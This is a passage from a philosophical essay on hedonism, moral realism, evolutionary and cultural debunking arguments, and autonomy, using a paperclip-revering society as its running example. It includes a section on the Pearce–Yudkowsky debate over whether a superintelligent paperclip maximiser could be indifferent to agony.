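2. We can't describe these qualities accurately without words like "good" and "bad".
3. We get our idea of intrinsic goodness from them. A creature that had never felt either might still pursue some things and avoid others, but it wouldn't know what it would be for something to justify pursuing it.
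4. So to be intrinsically good is simply to have the quality that pleasant experiences share.
5. We are directly aware of our own experiences, so we can observe that some of them are good.

To support the second step, Rawlette imagines a scientist listing every quality in human experience. He has written down the colours, sounds and smells, but two qualities remain that he can describe only as "good" or "positive" and "bad" or "negative". If he left out the evaluation, his description would be inaccurate. Rawlette concludes that in this case a fact about how the world is can also be a fact about what has value.

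Suppose the woman in the warehouse is delighted to hear that a flood has missed her crates. She could be wrong about the flood. If Rawlette is right, the woman is wrong to think that the paperclips are good in themselves, because paperclips don't feel anything. But she can hardly be wrong that her delight feels good, and for Rawlette that means it *is* good.

The moral sense theorist Francis Hutcheson described how such a mistake might arise. Sinhababu's *Pleasure is goodness; morality is universal* quotes him as saying that pleasure gives us our first idea of good, and that we then call the objects that cause it good. In the same way, a child who feels a warm glow when the hero pulls a paperclip from the furnace may come to think that the paperclip itself is good.

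Moore objected to definitions like Rawlette's. He thought that "good" and "pleasant" couldn't mean the same thing, because "Is pleasure good?" is a sensible question and "Is pleasure pleasant?" is a silly one. Rawlette replies that "good" has several meanings. It makes sense to ask whether a pleasure is good, because a pleasure that leads to a hangover, for example, can be bad overall. She accepts that a torturer's pleasure is intrinsically good, though the harm that comes from enjoying torture vastly outweighs it. But she thinks it makes no sense to say that pleasant feelings are intrinsically bad in every way. We would suspect that anyone who said this was talking about some other feeling.

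Few of her opponents would make that claim, which does sound bizarre. An anti-realist would more likely say that pleasant feelings are neither good nor bad in themselves and that people just like them. The monk who wishes that his peach weren't delicious may also think that its deliciousness has no value. We understand both of them and don't suspect that they have never felt pleasure. Rawlette could reply that people sometimes deny things that are true by definition, as a child may deny that a square is a rectangle. But we can correct the child by reminding her what she already means by "rectangle", and it is far from clear that the monk already means "pleasant" by "intrinsically good".

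Rawlette also has to explain why one person's pleasure or pain should matter to anyone else. She says that when she is in pain, it seems to her that she has a reason to get rid of it and also that anyone who can help ought to. She adds that the feeling doesn't refer to any particular person who should act. That seems inconclusive, since the feeling doesn't seem to refer to action at all. We could just as well conclude that it doesn't require anyone to act.

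### What is left after disagreement

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, defends a similar view without relying on a definition of goodness. He starts with moral disagreement. At the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor event in a happy ending. Sinhababu thinks history is full of moral disagreements as deep as this one. He argues that:

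- When people disagree about an objective moral question, at least one of them is wrong, so widespread disagreement means widespread error.
- If there is widespread error on a subject, we should keep only the beliefs about it that we formed in a reliable way.
- Whatever process produces most of our moral beliefs can't be reliable, because it must also have produced most of the errors.

Suppose that a hundred societies each teach their children that one kind of object matters above all others, and no two choose the same object. At most one society can be right, so upbringing gives the right answer at most 1% of the time. A citizen of the society that chose paperclips might say that other people's mistakes have no bearing on her own belief. Sinhababu would compare her to somebody who has never seen her own appendix but should still believe she has one, because other people turn out to have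 them. For the same reason, the citizen should expect to share other people's tendency to moral error.

Agreement among all hundred societies wouldn't help much. Sinhababu suggests that parents' influence over children's moral education may explain why so many cultures think people should support their elderly parents. He also thinks moral judgements come from feelings. If so, a child who cries over a melted paperclip and concludes that melting it was wrong is using the same method as an ancient Greek who felt that Telemachus had done well.

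Sinhababu thinks only one way of forming moral beliefs survives this argument, which is to look inward at an experience and see what it is like. When we look at a lemon, we can notice that our experience of yellow is bright. When we feel pleasure, he says, we can notice in the same way that the experience is good. He admits that he occasionally doubts this, but says that eating or drinking something pleasant convinces him again. If others have the same experience, theirs must be good too, just as their experience of the lemon must be bright.

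People disagree about pleasure as well. Some think that sexual pleasure is bad, for example. Sinhababu thinks their disgust or guilt overwhelms what they would otherwise learn from the pleasure, and he has already rejected disgust and guilt as unreliable sources. He concludes that we have no good reason to believe that paperclips, or anything else besides pleasure, are good in themselves, though he doesn't claim to have proved that paperclips are worthless.

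Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, objects that the argument assumes realism. If there are no objective moral truths, people can disagree about paperclips without anyone being wrong. Gloor also thinks that someone deeply unsure what is right should not be confident that there is an objective answer, so only people who already accept hedonism could use the argument. Sinhababu openly assumes that morality is objective, and he can conclude that if there are moral truths we can know, they are about pleasure. That would still be an important result, but it gives an anti-realist in the paperclip society no reason to change her mind.

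Even a realist might doubt that introspection is reliable about value. Sinhababu points out that Eric Schwitzgebel, a sceptic about introspection, accepts that we can tell when we are in serious pain. But we can partly check reports of pain against injuries and behaviour, and we have no similar check on reports that pain is *bad*. In *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, Sinhababu treats the belief that a sound has volume and the belief that pleasure is good as products of the same reliable process. Yet when other philosophers defend moral intuition by pointing to intuition's success in mathematics, he replies that a process can be reliable on one subject and not on another. His critics can likewise reply that introspection may be reliable about volume but not about goodness, unless the goodness of pleasure is the same sort of feature as the volume of a sound.

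### One more fact about the world

In *Against meta-ethical hedonism*, Joe Carlsmith argues that pleasure does not show its own worth, at least not in the sense that hedonists need. He is willing to grant that all pleasures share a felt quality, and that we know this quality more directly than we know anything outside our minds. He also accepts that our convictions about pleasure and pain are unusually strong. But he doesn't think any of this gives us a special way of knowing that pleasure matters.

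Carlsmith imagines a conversation between a hedonist and a nihilist, who thinks nothing has value. The nihilist agrees that pleasure feels good and that he couldn't be mistaken about how it feels. The hedonist takes this as an admission that pleasure is good, but the nihilist was only describing the feeling, not saying that anyone has a reason to bring it about.

Some realists think value is something over and above the natural world, which includes our feelings. If they are right, Carlsmith says, the extra value could belong to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, yet pleasure would feel exactly as it does now and we would still believe it was good. The hedonist could reply that being directly aware of pleasure means being aware of everything about it, including its value. But someone can be vividly aware of a headache without knowing anything about her neurons, even if the headache is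 nothing more than their activity.

Other realists, such as Rawlette, think that value is part of the natural world. If goodness is pleasantness, we observe goodness whenever we feel pleasure, but we need a reason to accept that definition. Suppose a hedonist tells the woman in the warehouse to keep her belief that her hot bath is good and give up her belief that paperclips are good, because she observes the bath's goodness directly. She can answer that she observes only how pleasant the bath is. To persuade her that nothing else could be good in itself, the hedonist has to argue about the meaning of "good", and she can't settle that argument by paying closer attention to how the bath feels.

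Rawlette's best reply is to ask where else the woman could have got the idea of something being good in itself. Carlsmith thinks this reply depends on a detailed theory of how people acquire concepts, which is hard to assess by introspection. A concept can also extend beyond the experience it came from. Children may get their first idea of number by counting their fingers, but numbers are not the fingers they counted.

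Sinhababu gives another argument from the feeling of pleasure to its value. He defines a good thing as one that should please everyone who could possibly make moral judgements. He argues that people "should" have a feeling when it is accurate, just as they should see a lemon as yellow. A feeling is accurate, he says, if it resembles what it is about. For example, when you empathise with a friend, your sadness is accurate if she is sad too. Hope and delight are pleasant, so on this view they are accurate only about pleasure, and only pleasure is good. The woman's delight about the crate on the dead moon would be inaccurate, because the crate has no feelings for her delight to resemble.

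This would answer Carlsmith if we had to accept that accurate feelings resemble their objects. But a smoke alarm can be accurate without being hot, and someone can be rightly proud of a geometry proof although the proof has no feelings. Sinhababu defends the resemblance requirement as the only naturalistic standard by which everyone's pleasure could be accurate about a single kind of thing. That is a reason to accept it only if we already expect that a single kind of thing should please everyone.

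Carlsmith allows that if consciousness is something beyond the physical world, it is puzzling how we know about it, and perhaps we know about value in a similarly puzzling way. But he would expect such knowledge to extend to other moral convictions, like the belief that it is wrong to force somebody into a more pleasant life against her will. Pleasure would then lose its special position, and the elders could try claiming to know about paperclips in the same way.

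### Whether pain is bad because we mind it

Rawlette's former teacher Sharon Street rejects the hedonist's account of the feeling itself. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Street suggests that pain is a sensation that a creature unreflectively takes as a reason to do whatever would stop it. She thinks the badness of pain depends on this attitude. If so, pain isn't intrinsically bad in the strict sense, and by the same reasoning pleasure isn't intrinsically good. Pain would be bad because somebody minds it, and an anti-realist would say the same about melting a paperclip.

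Christine Korsgaard says that lying down or taking a tranquilliser can help people cope with pain, even though the sensations don't change. If pain were bad just because of the sensations, it would be hard to see why relaxing should help.

Rawlette replies that patients on morphine lose a *feeling* of badness, not just an urge or a judgement. People sometimes pull away from harm by reflex without consciously feeling pain, so pain must be more than avoidance. Newborn babies seem to feel pain although they can't form a plan to avoid it.

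Rawlette's most interesting evidence comes from Paul Brand, a surgeon who worked with leprosy patients. Many of them had lost feeling in their hands and feet and kept injuring themselves, so he designed gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned them of danger. The patients often ignored the warnings. Brand's team then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, but the patients preferred to switch it off. Rawlette infers that the mind needs a danger signal that is both felt and motivating, and she thinks the mind uses pain because pain is intrinsically bad.

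Brand's experience suggests that pain moves people in a way that information alone may not. Street could accept this, since on her view a creature in pain already treats the sensation as something to stop. The patients switched off a system that was protecting their fingers, which is good evidence that they wanted to avoid pain for its own sake. But this is evidence about what they valued, like the woman's willingness to spend a week's wages on a crate at the bottom of a lake, and it can't show that pain would be bad regardless of anyone's attitude to it.

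### How much we learn from feeling good

Gloor thinks that even if introspection teaches us that pleasure is good, it teaches us much less than hedonists need. Few people would deny that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that people often come to want it. Hedonists go further and claim that more pleasure is always better than less, that it would be a mistake not to value every pleasure, and that no experience is desirable in itself unless it contains some pleasure. Gloor doesn't see how anyone could discover all this by examining a pleasant feeling.

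He uses himself as a counterexample. If he could live happily for millions of years, but only after a lot of hard work, he wouldn't be motivated to do the work. As long as nobody else was affected, he would rather have a short and easy life. He doesn't think laziness explains this, because he does work hard for other people. He also doesn't think pleasure feels different to him than to a hedonist.

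Sinhababu could answer part of this, because he thinks we can notice an experience getting better as the pleasure increases, just as we notice more brightness when yellow replaces black. That gives some reason to think more pleasure is better within a single experience. But it doesn't obviously settle whether an hour of ecstasy is worth a month of mild boredom, or whether we should create additional happy people.

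The hedonist can also reply that Gloor has described what motivates him, not what is valuable. People skip dental appointments they know are worth keeping, and realists don't think a truth has to convince everybody. This is a fair defence of realism in general, but a weaker one of Rawlette and Sinhababu, who think anyone who feels pleasure can observe its value. If a thoughtful person looks for that value and finds only a feeling he likes, Rawlette and Sinhababu need a convincing explanation of what he has missed.

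Gloor's objection has less force against agony than against pleasure. A man with a kidney stone would find it absurd to call his pain merely "objectionable", and he doesn't need a theory of value to want it to stop. But the pain doesn't teach him how to weigh it against someone else's. A taught value can give clearer guidance. Lying in a hot bath doesn't teach anyone a rule about maximising pleasure, but the elders' stories can include the rule that two crates are always better than one.

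### The paperclip machine

In 2013 the British philosopher David Pearce had a long argument, mainly with Eliezer Yudkowsky, about the paperclip maximiser, the machine from the original paperclip thought experiment. They argued in the comments under "Decision Theory FAQ", a post on LessWrong, the rationality forum Yudkowsky founded. Pearce agreed that somebody could make human beings value paperclips above happiness, perhaps with electrodes, conditioning and indoctrination. But he denied that a superintelligent being could understand agony and remain indifferent to it. He thought that anyone who isn't profoundly disturbed by torture hasn't understood it.

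Another commenter objected that Pearce's reasoning would equally show that anyone who doesn't want to maximise paperclips hasn't understood their appeal. It would mean that if we met a creature that experienced paperclips as wonderful, and we fully understood its experience, we would have to start making paperclips too.

Yudkowsky agreed about the symmetry, but mainly replied that the machine could work out exactly how human brains produce happiness, and predict what people would do for it and even what philosophers would write about it, without feeling or wanting any happiness itself. He argued that if Pearce insisted this wasn't real knowledge, then Pearce could never know what it was like to be a conscious paperclip maximiser either, because knowing would make him feel compelled to make paperclips.

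Yudkowsky also thought that happiness seems desirable in itself because the brain contains an instruction to pursue it. We experience this instruction from the inside and mistake it for a feature of happiness that any mind would recognise. He still said that a universe full of happiness is better than one full of paperclips, but that the machine wouldn't care which is better.

In reply, Pearce asked whether a mind without motivation could still be blissfully happy. He mentioned reports that heroin produces bliss without desire, and research suggesting that drugs can produce pleasure and desire separately. This is a reasonable challenge to Yudkowsky, because if bliss can occur without motivation, its apparent goodness may not be just an instruction to pursue it. But it is also a problem for Pearce, because if a person can feel bliss without being moved to seek it, a machine might understand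 bliss completely and not be moved either.

Pearce's claim about agony is more plausible, but it still faces counterexamples. The commenter shminux pointed out that psychopaths understand other people's feelings very well without sharing them. Pearce answered that psychopaths have a profound cognitive deficit, since they fail to see that they aren't the centre of the universe. Sadists are a harder case for him, because they need to know how much their victims are suffering in order to enjoy causing it.

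### Looking for an agony about paperclips

The commenter's comparison between agony and paperclips depends partly on whether anyone could experience paperclips, or the lack of them, the way people experience agony. Yudkowsky's machine couldn't, because it has no pleasure or pain and needs no feelings to make paperclips. Pearce said he wasn't sure what a feeling of "clippiness" would even be. The woman in the warehouse is a better test because she has strong feelings about paperclips.

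Suppose she hears that thieves have melted down her whole stock, and she is so horrified that she can't sleep. She may accept a drug that takes away the horror so that she can rest, but she will still think that something terrible has happened. By contrast, once morphine ends the agony of the man with the kidney stone, he has only the stone left to worry about. His agony was bad in itself, if anything is, while her horror was a response to something else that she considered bad.

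If the news turns out to be false, the woman will be relieved that nothing happened to the paperclips. But even if the doctors find no stone, the man was still in agony and was mistaken only about its cause. So her horror doesn't show her that melting paperclips is bad in the way that, according to hedonists, his agony shows him that agony is bad. Her horror resembles agony most in being unpleasant, and that unpleasantness is ordinary suffering, which hedonists already count as bad.

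One LessWrong commenter suggested obsessive-compulsive disorder as a human analogy for a hypothetical feeling that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant but still makes paperclips seem supremely important. Someone with this disorder may feel that a crooked pile of papers is unbearably wrong. But that feeling is usually distressing, and if treatment gets rid of it, she probably won't think the papers were ever a disaster. A pull without distress might be more like the attraction of Berridge's rats to the rod that shocked them. It could make a person gather paperclips all day without giving her any reason to think paperclips are good.

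But if a strong pull towards paperclips doesn't show that they are good, a strong urge to escape agony doesn't show that agony is bad. The hedonist's argument works only if we feel the badness of agony as well as the urge to escape it, which Rawlette asserts and Street denies.

Pearce's critics can also make their main point without an agony about paperclips, as long as a mind can understand something that matters enormously to someone else without caring about it. The sadist seems to do this with other people's agony. It is much harder to imagine someone who is in agony herself, with nothing to dull it, and doesn't mind at all. But that is unsurprising if minding it is part of what agony is. A person who values paperclips can't be indifferent to them either, and this doesn't show that paperclips matter.

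## Whether learning where a value came from discredits it

A foreigner watches the woman in the warehouse turn down a good price for her oldest crate and tells her, "You only care about paperclips because your elders raised you to." She can't deny it, because if she had grown up abroad with her cousin, she would have sold the crate and wondered why anyone had kept it. But we could say something similar about almost anything people care about, so the foreigner has to explain why his remark should trouble her.

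### What the foreigner has to show

His remark is the start of a debunking argument, which aims to show that a belief or value loses support because its cause had nothing to do with whether it is correct. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the general form of such arguments. Applied to the woman, it goes roughly like this:

1. She believes that paperclips are worth caring about for their own sake because she grew up on stories about them.
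2. The stories would have given her this belief whether or not it was true.
3. If someone learns that a belief of hers came from a process unconnected with its truth, and she has no other support for it, she is no longer justified in holding it.
4. So, unless she has other support, she is no longer justified in believing that paperclips are worth caring about for their own sake.

Kahane compares such a process to flipping a coin. Someone who lets a coin decide what she believes may be right by luck, but once she remembers how she formed the belief, she has no reason to keep it. But paperclips might still be worth caring about, and the foreigner has given her no reason to believe that they aren't.

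He also has to show that the stories explain her belief completely enough. Every belief has some causes that are irrelevant to its truth. Kahane suggests that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't count against relativity. Kahane also mentions a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, the disease might have led Marx to look for good reasons for his views, and those reasons might have sustained the views from then on.

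The woman could say that the stories only introduced her to paperclips, and that she then discovered their worth. But she would have to tell the foreigner what she discovered. If she mentions the neat double loop, he will ask whether it would impress her so much without the stories, because the influence that produces a belief can also make bad reasons for it look good.

If he keeps asking why, she will eventually appeal to her intuition that the existence of paperclips is simply good. His argument is especially dangerous because, if he discredits that intuition, she probably has nothing to replace it with.

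### Why she can go on caring

The argument applies to her belief that paperclips have worth, because that belief could be true or false. It doesn't apply to her desire for there to be paperclips, which can be satisfied or frustrated but can't be true or false. A man who supports a football club because his father did usually knows that this is why he supports it, and he carries on. He has a problem only if he also claims that his club plays the best football.

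So the woman can accept the whole argument and keep guarding her crates. She would have to stop telling the foreigner that he is blind to the worth of paperclips, and say only that she wants them to exist. She might find this hard, because if her concern depends on thinking that paperclips are precious, it may fade once she stops thinking so. But that would be a fact about her psychology, and people who stop believing that something has objective worth often care about it as much as before.

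Kahane points out that debunking arguments also presuppose realism about value. An anti-realist who thinks that worth depends on what people care about after reflection needn't worry that her upbringing led her away from an independent truth, but she can still be mistaken about what has worth. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) describes a man who thinks he has a reason to treat outsiders worse. On one anti-realist view, he is wrong if he would give up that judgement after making all his values consistent with one another. The woman might similarly find that her nights in the warehouse conflict with something she cares about more, such as her children.

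### Cohen's puzzle

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen was troubled by how much his convictions owed to his upbringing in a communist family in Montreal. In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), he imagines identical twins who grow up apart, one as a Presbyterian and the other as a Catholic. They meet as adults and argue about religion. Then each realises that if they had swapped homes, each would be arguing the other's side.

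Cohen gives another example from his own life. He went to Oxford as a graduate student when he could have gone to Harvard. Most Oxford philosophers accepted a sharp distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is, while most at Harvard, influenced by W. V. Quine, rejected it. Cohen accepted the distinction but thought he would probably have rejected it at Harvard, even though philosophers at both universities knew the same arguments.

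His puzzle is that the following claims all seem plausible but can't all be true:

- It is irrational to keep believing one thing over a rival view when you know you have no good reason to prefer it.
- You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival view.
- People who reflect on their upbringing often find that they can't justifiably think this.
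- These people usually keep their convictions, and they aren't all irrational.

One reply is that growing up elsewhere often means missing some evidence. Suppose the woman learned at school that water and oxygen make iron rust, but would have learned in another country that spirits do. She was lucky in her school, but she needn't doubt her chemistry, because the school gave her evidence. She can also test it by leaving one nail in a damp jar and another in a dry one. So she can justifiably think she has better grounds than people who believe in the spirits.

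This reply deals with many convictions that depend on where someone grew up, but it doesn't help much with Cohen's choice of university, since the arguments were the same at both universities. The woman's belief in paperclips is more like Cohen's belief than like her beliefs about chemistry. A foreigner brought up to revere bottle tops can also point to moving stories, wise elders and strong feelings. If her grounds are no better than the foreigner's, she should be less confident that paperclips have worth.

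Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when they disagree with people who are equally well placed to judge. He thinks their own position will inevitably still seem true to them, but they can stop believing that it, rather than the other people's position, is correct. The woman could take the same attitude. Paperclips would still look precious to her, but she would no longer claim to see something that the bottle-top lover has missed.

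Cohen's puzzle, like the foreigner's argument, is about beliefs. If the twins had grown up loving different hymns, without claiming that their own hymns were better, they would have had nothing to argue about. So someone who thinks it is irrational to *want* a crate of paperclips on a dead moon needs another way to criticise the woman.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Richard Brandt proposed a test for desires in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He calls a desire rational if it would survive, or would arise from, what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it would fade. In this process, a person repeatedly pictures the relevant facts, as vividly as she can and at the right times, such as when she is about to act on the desire. Facts are relevant if thinking about them would affect what she wants, and they may come from science or from other publicly available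 evidence. No one may try to sway her with praise, blame, rewards or punishments.

She doesn't have to go through the procedure for her desire to count as irrational, because what matters is what would happen if she did. Brandt expected facts to change even what people want for its own sake, since he thought that people acquire most such desires through conditioning. If a child came to dislike something because it happened to occur along with something unpleasant, repeatedly picturing it as it really is should weaken the dislike. Hartley's counter-associations work in much the same way, but Brandt turns them into a test. (The electric shocks in conversion therapy would break his rules.)

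Brandt describes four kinds of desire that would probably fade. Some depend on false beliefs. Others generalise from an unusual experience, as when someone avoids all dogs because one bit him. Early deprivation can make a desire too strong, as when someone who went without affection as a child can never get enough praise as an adult. Parents, teachers or the media may also pass on an attitude towards something the child has never experienced.

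Brandt calls a culturally produced desire artificial if experience of the thing desired could not have produced it. For example, a girl may absorb her parents' contempt for a low-status job. If she later pictures the work as it is and remembers where the contempt came from, she may find the job less repellent. Brandt doesn't object to teaching as such, since parents who bring up a child to love music may only be instilling early a love that listening would have produced later.

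By this standard, the woman's desire for crates of paperclips on moons looks artificial. Office workers handle paperclips for forty years without wanting this, and her cousin, who loves the feel of them, doesn't want it either.

To run Brandt's test, we could have her sit down every evening for a month, just before she checks the locks, and picture facts like these:

- A machine bends ordinary steel wire into paperclips all day long, and could as easily make more.
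- A staple held together the famous peace treaty.
- Her elders looked grave whenever a paperclip snapped, and she copied them before she was old enough to ask why.
- Children in another country feel just as strongly about bottle tops.
- The crate on the dead moon will sit in the dark for millions of years without making any difference to anyone.
- She could spend her nights with her family.

If she cares about paperclips only because of the treaty, picturing the staple should be enough to end the desire. If paperclips mainly remind her of approval, the desire may fade gradually, as the child's expectation of praise faded under the conditioning rule when the adults stopped praising her. But if the thought of safe paperclips has become rewarding in itself, picturing the crate on the moon may strengthen her desire. She could finish the month knowing all the facts and still want the crate. Brandt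 accepts that a desire that wouldn't fade isn't irrational, so he would have to accept that hers isn't irrational.

This is a problem for his test, because foolish desires can be very persistent. A man may know everything about germs, picture it vividly and still want to wash his hands forty times a day. Good desires may also fail the test. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Allan Gibbard suggests that someone who vividly pictured what happens inside people's bodies might no longer want to eat in company. An honest civil servant might start taking bribes if he pictured clearly enough everything the money could buy.

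Brandt could reply that these people haven't pictured all the facts. The diner should also think about the conversation, and the civil servant about the people whom corruption hurts. This would help in some cases, but the thought of the conversation may not affect the diner as much as the thought of the intestines. The test seems to measure how well a desire stands up to a particular person's imagination, which isn't the same as how sensible the desire is.

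It can still be useful to someone who suspects that her desire depends on not looking too closely. If the woman refuses to visit a paperclip factory because she fears it would weaken her devotion, she already has some reason to distrust that devotion.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Hedonists sometimes use debunking arguments against their rivals. Kahane reports Crisp's earlier suggestion that people value accomplishment apart from pleasure only because early societies that valued it did better than those that didn't. But our attitudes to pleasure and pain also have causes, including evolution, and these may discredit the hedonist's belief if the woman's upbringing discredits hers.

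Street argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that took danger as a reason to do something would be unlikely to leave descendants. Most people think they have reasons to stay alive, to put their children before strangers and to return favours, as we would expect if evolution had shaped their values. Street thinks this influence is mostly indirect. Evolution gave people basic tendencies, similar to a bird's urge to feed its chicks, and these affect the judgements that people later put into words. Culture and reflection also affect those judgements, but if we had evolved to be more like lions, men might often feel called on to kill other men's children.

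Realists have to explain how evolution's influence on our values is related to the truths about value they believe in. If they say it is unrelated, Street says, then our values could match those truths only by luck, just as someone who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat could get there only by luck.

A realist could reply that reflection helps us correct our values. Street answers that we can only assess some of our values by relying on others. If evolution has distorted all of them, she thinks, the values we rely on would be as unreliable as the ones we are assessing.

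Realists could instead say that evolution favoured creatures who recognised truths about value. Derek Parfit suggested that natural selection may have favoured our ancestors for their ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street replies that this is a scientific hypothesis, and she offers another. Valuing survival led our ancestors to do things that kept them alive, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot surface. This would have worked whether or not survival was really good. Street argues that her hypothesis is better because it is simpler and makes clearer why people value the particular things they do.

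So realists have to either concede that most of our values are probably mistaken or accept a poor scientific explanation. Street concludes that we should give up realism. If what is good depends on what we value, it is no coincidence that we tend to value good things.

### Pain in Street's argument

Hedonists will probably feel that pain is an exception. Street argues that pain is bad because we mind it, using a second dilemma about whether a sensation can count as pain if the creature feeling it doesn't mind it.

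A patient with a broken leg who took a drug that made him enjoy the sensation would still have good reasons to let the leg heal, since he wants to walk. But it seems implausible that the sensation itself would give him a further reason to get rid of it. Some realists may insist that it would, and Street asks them why nearly all of us dislike such sensations. Evolution provides an obvious answer without assuming that the sensations are bad, because animals that enjoyed breaking their bones would have left few descendants.

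If it can't, then the realist has already made the badness of pain depend on the minding. Street makes the same argument about pleasure.

This second half of her argument is less damaging to hedonists than it looks. They can agree that minding is part of agony and still hold that agony is bad whatever anyone *believes* about it. A man in agony who had been convinced by a philosopher that suffering isn't bad would still be in a bad state. Street wouldn't call this full realism, because she counts even unreflective minding as an evaluative attitude, but most hedonists would probably be satisfied with it. They still have to explain how they know that agony is bad, when evolution would have led them to think so whether or not it was true.

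### Whether hedonism survives

de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, try to answer Street by identifying a moral belief that evolution doesn't explain. This is the belief that one individual's good matters as much as another's. Natural selection favours creatures that put themselves and their relatives first, so it is hard to see why it would produce a belief in complete impartiality. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think we reach this belief through a general ability to reason, which evolved because it is useful in so many other ways.

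They wanted this to settle an old dispute between utilitarianism and rational egoism, the view that each person has reason to pursue only their own good. Crisp points out that the egoist can use the same defence. Evolution favours special concern for oneself and one's relatives, so it doesn't favour pure selfishness any more than pure impartiality. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, returned to the question of whether egoism is easier to debunk.

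The principle of impartiality doesn't tell us what is good for anyone. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend hedonism as the answer and hold that it too survives the evolutionary challenge. Bartle (2022), in *Defending Normative Realism Against Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, likewise claims that realism is immune to these arguments when combined with hedonistic utilitarianism.

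In *Evolution and Impartiality*, Kahane (2014) doubts that de Lazari-Radek and Singer can hold both impartiality and hedonism, because they reject partiality on the grounds that evolution explains it, and evolution explains the belief that pain is bad at least as easily. In their 2012 paper, they had already accepted that an evolutionary explanation of that belief was plausible. They argued that if evolution undermined every theory of what is good for people, no theory would have an advantage over the others.

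Kahane compares this to two members of a cult who disagree about what makes their leader great. When they learn that they both admire him only because of brainwashing, they should conclude that they have no reason to think he is great, rather than go back to their disagreement.

He also denies that evolution threatens every theory equally. Evolution easily explains why we value pleasure, but it has more trouble explaining why anyone would think the best life consists of celibate communion with God. If we rejected every value that evolution explains, we might end up with a view much stranger than Singer's. Presumably none of the woman's ancestors had more children because they guarded paperclips, so the evolutionary argument alone would not undermine her belief, even though the stories do.

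If a value has lost its justification, applying it impartially doesn't restore that justification. In his 2011 paper, Kahane imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. Someone tells him that his own backyard isn't special, so he ought to count all the grass in the world. But if it is pointless to count the grass in one backyard, it is pointless to count it everywhere. Similarly, a reformer might persuade the paperclip society that foreign paperclips matter as much as its own. This would remove an arbitrary distinction, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to care about paperclips.

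Bramble defends the hedonist by denying that our beliefs about pleasure and pain are so easy to debunk. One reason to agree with him is that an animal that hates pain will avoid it whether or not it believes pain is bad, so the belief might not help it survive. But evolution could still explain the belief indirectly, by making us hate pain, because people tend to believe that what they hate is bad. In the same way, the woman came to believe that paperclips are precious because the stories made her love them.

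Kahane also considers Knut Skarsaune's reply that if pain really is bad, evolution gave us a true belief by leading us to think so, even though natural selection doesn't favour beliefs for being true. Kahane answers that this defends the belief that pain is bad only if we may assume it from the start. Perhaps we may, since it is hard to defend trusting our eyes without assuming that we sometimes see correctly. But then the woman could try starting from her conviction about paperclips. Parents may also start from their conviction that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer then lose their argument against partiality.

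The hedonist can say that his conviction is much firmer than hers, that nearly everyone shares it, and that he is directly aware that pain is bad. Kahane finds it plausible that pain is bad because of how it feels, but he doubts that introspection could tell us this without any influence from evolution. He concludes that evolution either undermines both partiality and our beliefs about suffering or undermines neither. He suspects that many people would rather give up realism than stop believing that suffering is bad.

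### An older source or a better one

In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid thought we should have more confidence in beliefs we form naturally, before anyone teaches us. If he was right, the hedonist's belief that pain is bad has a better source than the woman's belief about paperclips. This made sense for Reid because he thought God had designed our minds. But natural selection favours whatever helps creatures reproduce, which is no more obviously connected with what is good than the elders' stories are. Kahane adds that if some of our values came from random genetic changes, their source would be even more like a coin flip.

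Parfit observed about other widespread attitudes that if evolution would have given us all an attitude whether or not it was justified, the fact that we share it isn't evidence that it is justified. Similarly, a million people who read the same newspaper report aren't a million independent witnesses. If evolution would have made us all think pain is bad whether or not it is, then the fact that people everywhere think so, while only one society reveres paperclips, doesn't help to justify our view of pain.

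Street says that her dilemma arises for any cause, not just evolution, that has a large enough influence on our values, if we can explain that influence without supposing that the values are correct. The elders' stories clearly meet both conditions. They probably also relied on evolution, since they wouldn't have worked on children with no tendency to copy adults or feel sorry for small things that break.

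In one respect a culture may even be a better source of values than natural selection, which doesn't respond to objections. People can argue with their elders, and the elders can change a story when a historian finds the staple. A society that had argued openly about its values for centuries might have got rid of some mistakes, though the paperclip society doesn't seem to have argued much about its own.

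So evolution is only an older source of beliefs about what has worth. But evolution also gave us pleasure and pain themselves, whereas the stories only changed how people feel about some steel wire. Explaining why a burn hurts doesn't make the pain any less real. A hedonist who thinks the worth of pleasure lies in the feeling can therefore say that the feeling's origin doesn't matter. He still needs a reason to believe that the feeling has worth, and the fact that nobody had to teach him to like it doesn't give him one.

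## Whether a value instilled by others is the person's own

The foreigner also objects that even if the woman is entitled to go on wanting paperclips to exist, the desire isn't really hers, because her elders needed people to guard the warehouse and brought her up to be one of them.

The foreigner is complaining about the woman's autonomy, or self-government. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), theories of autonomy usually include competency conditions, which cover abilities such as reasoning and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which require that the desires and values a person acts on are in some sense her own. The woman reasons well and has plenty of self-control, so the foreigner must think her concern for paperclips is inauthentic.

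A person can want something for its own sake without wanting it authentically. Suppose the woman's brother left the paperclip society at twenty and now finds it ridiculous. When he reads that a flood is heading for a warehouse, he would still secretly give a week's wages to save one crate, even if he could instead take a pill that made him forget the flood. He wants those paperclips to survive for their own sake, but he wishes he didn't, and he feels that his elders still control part of his mind.

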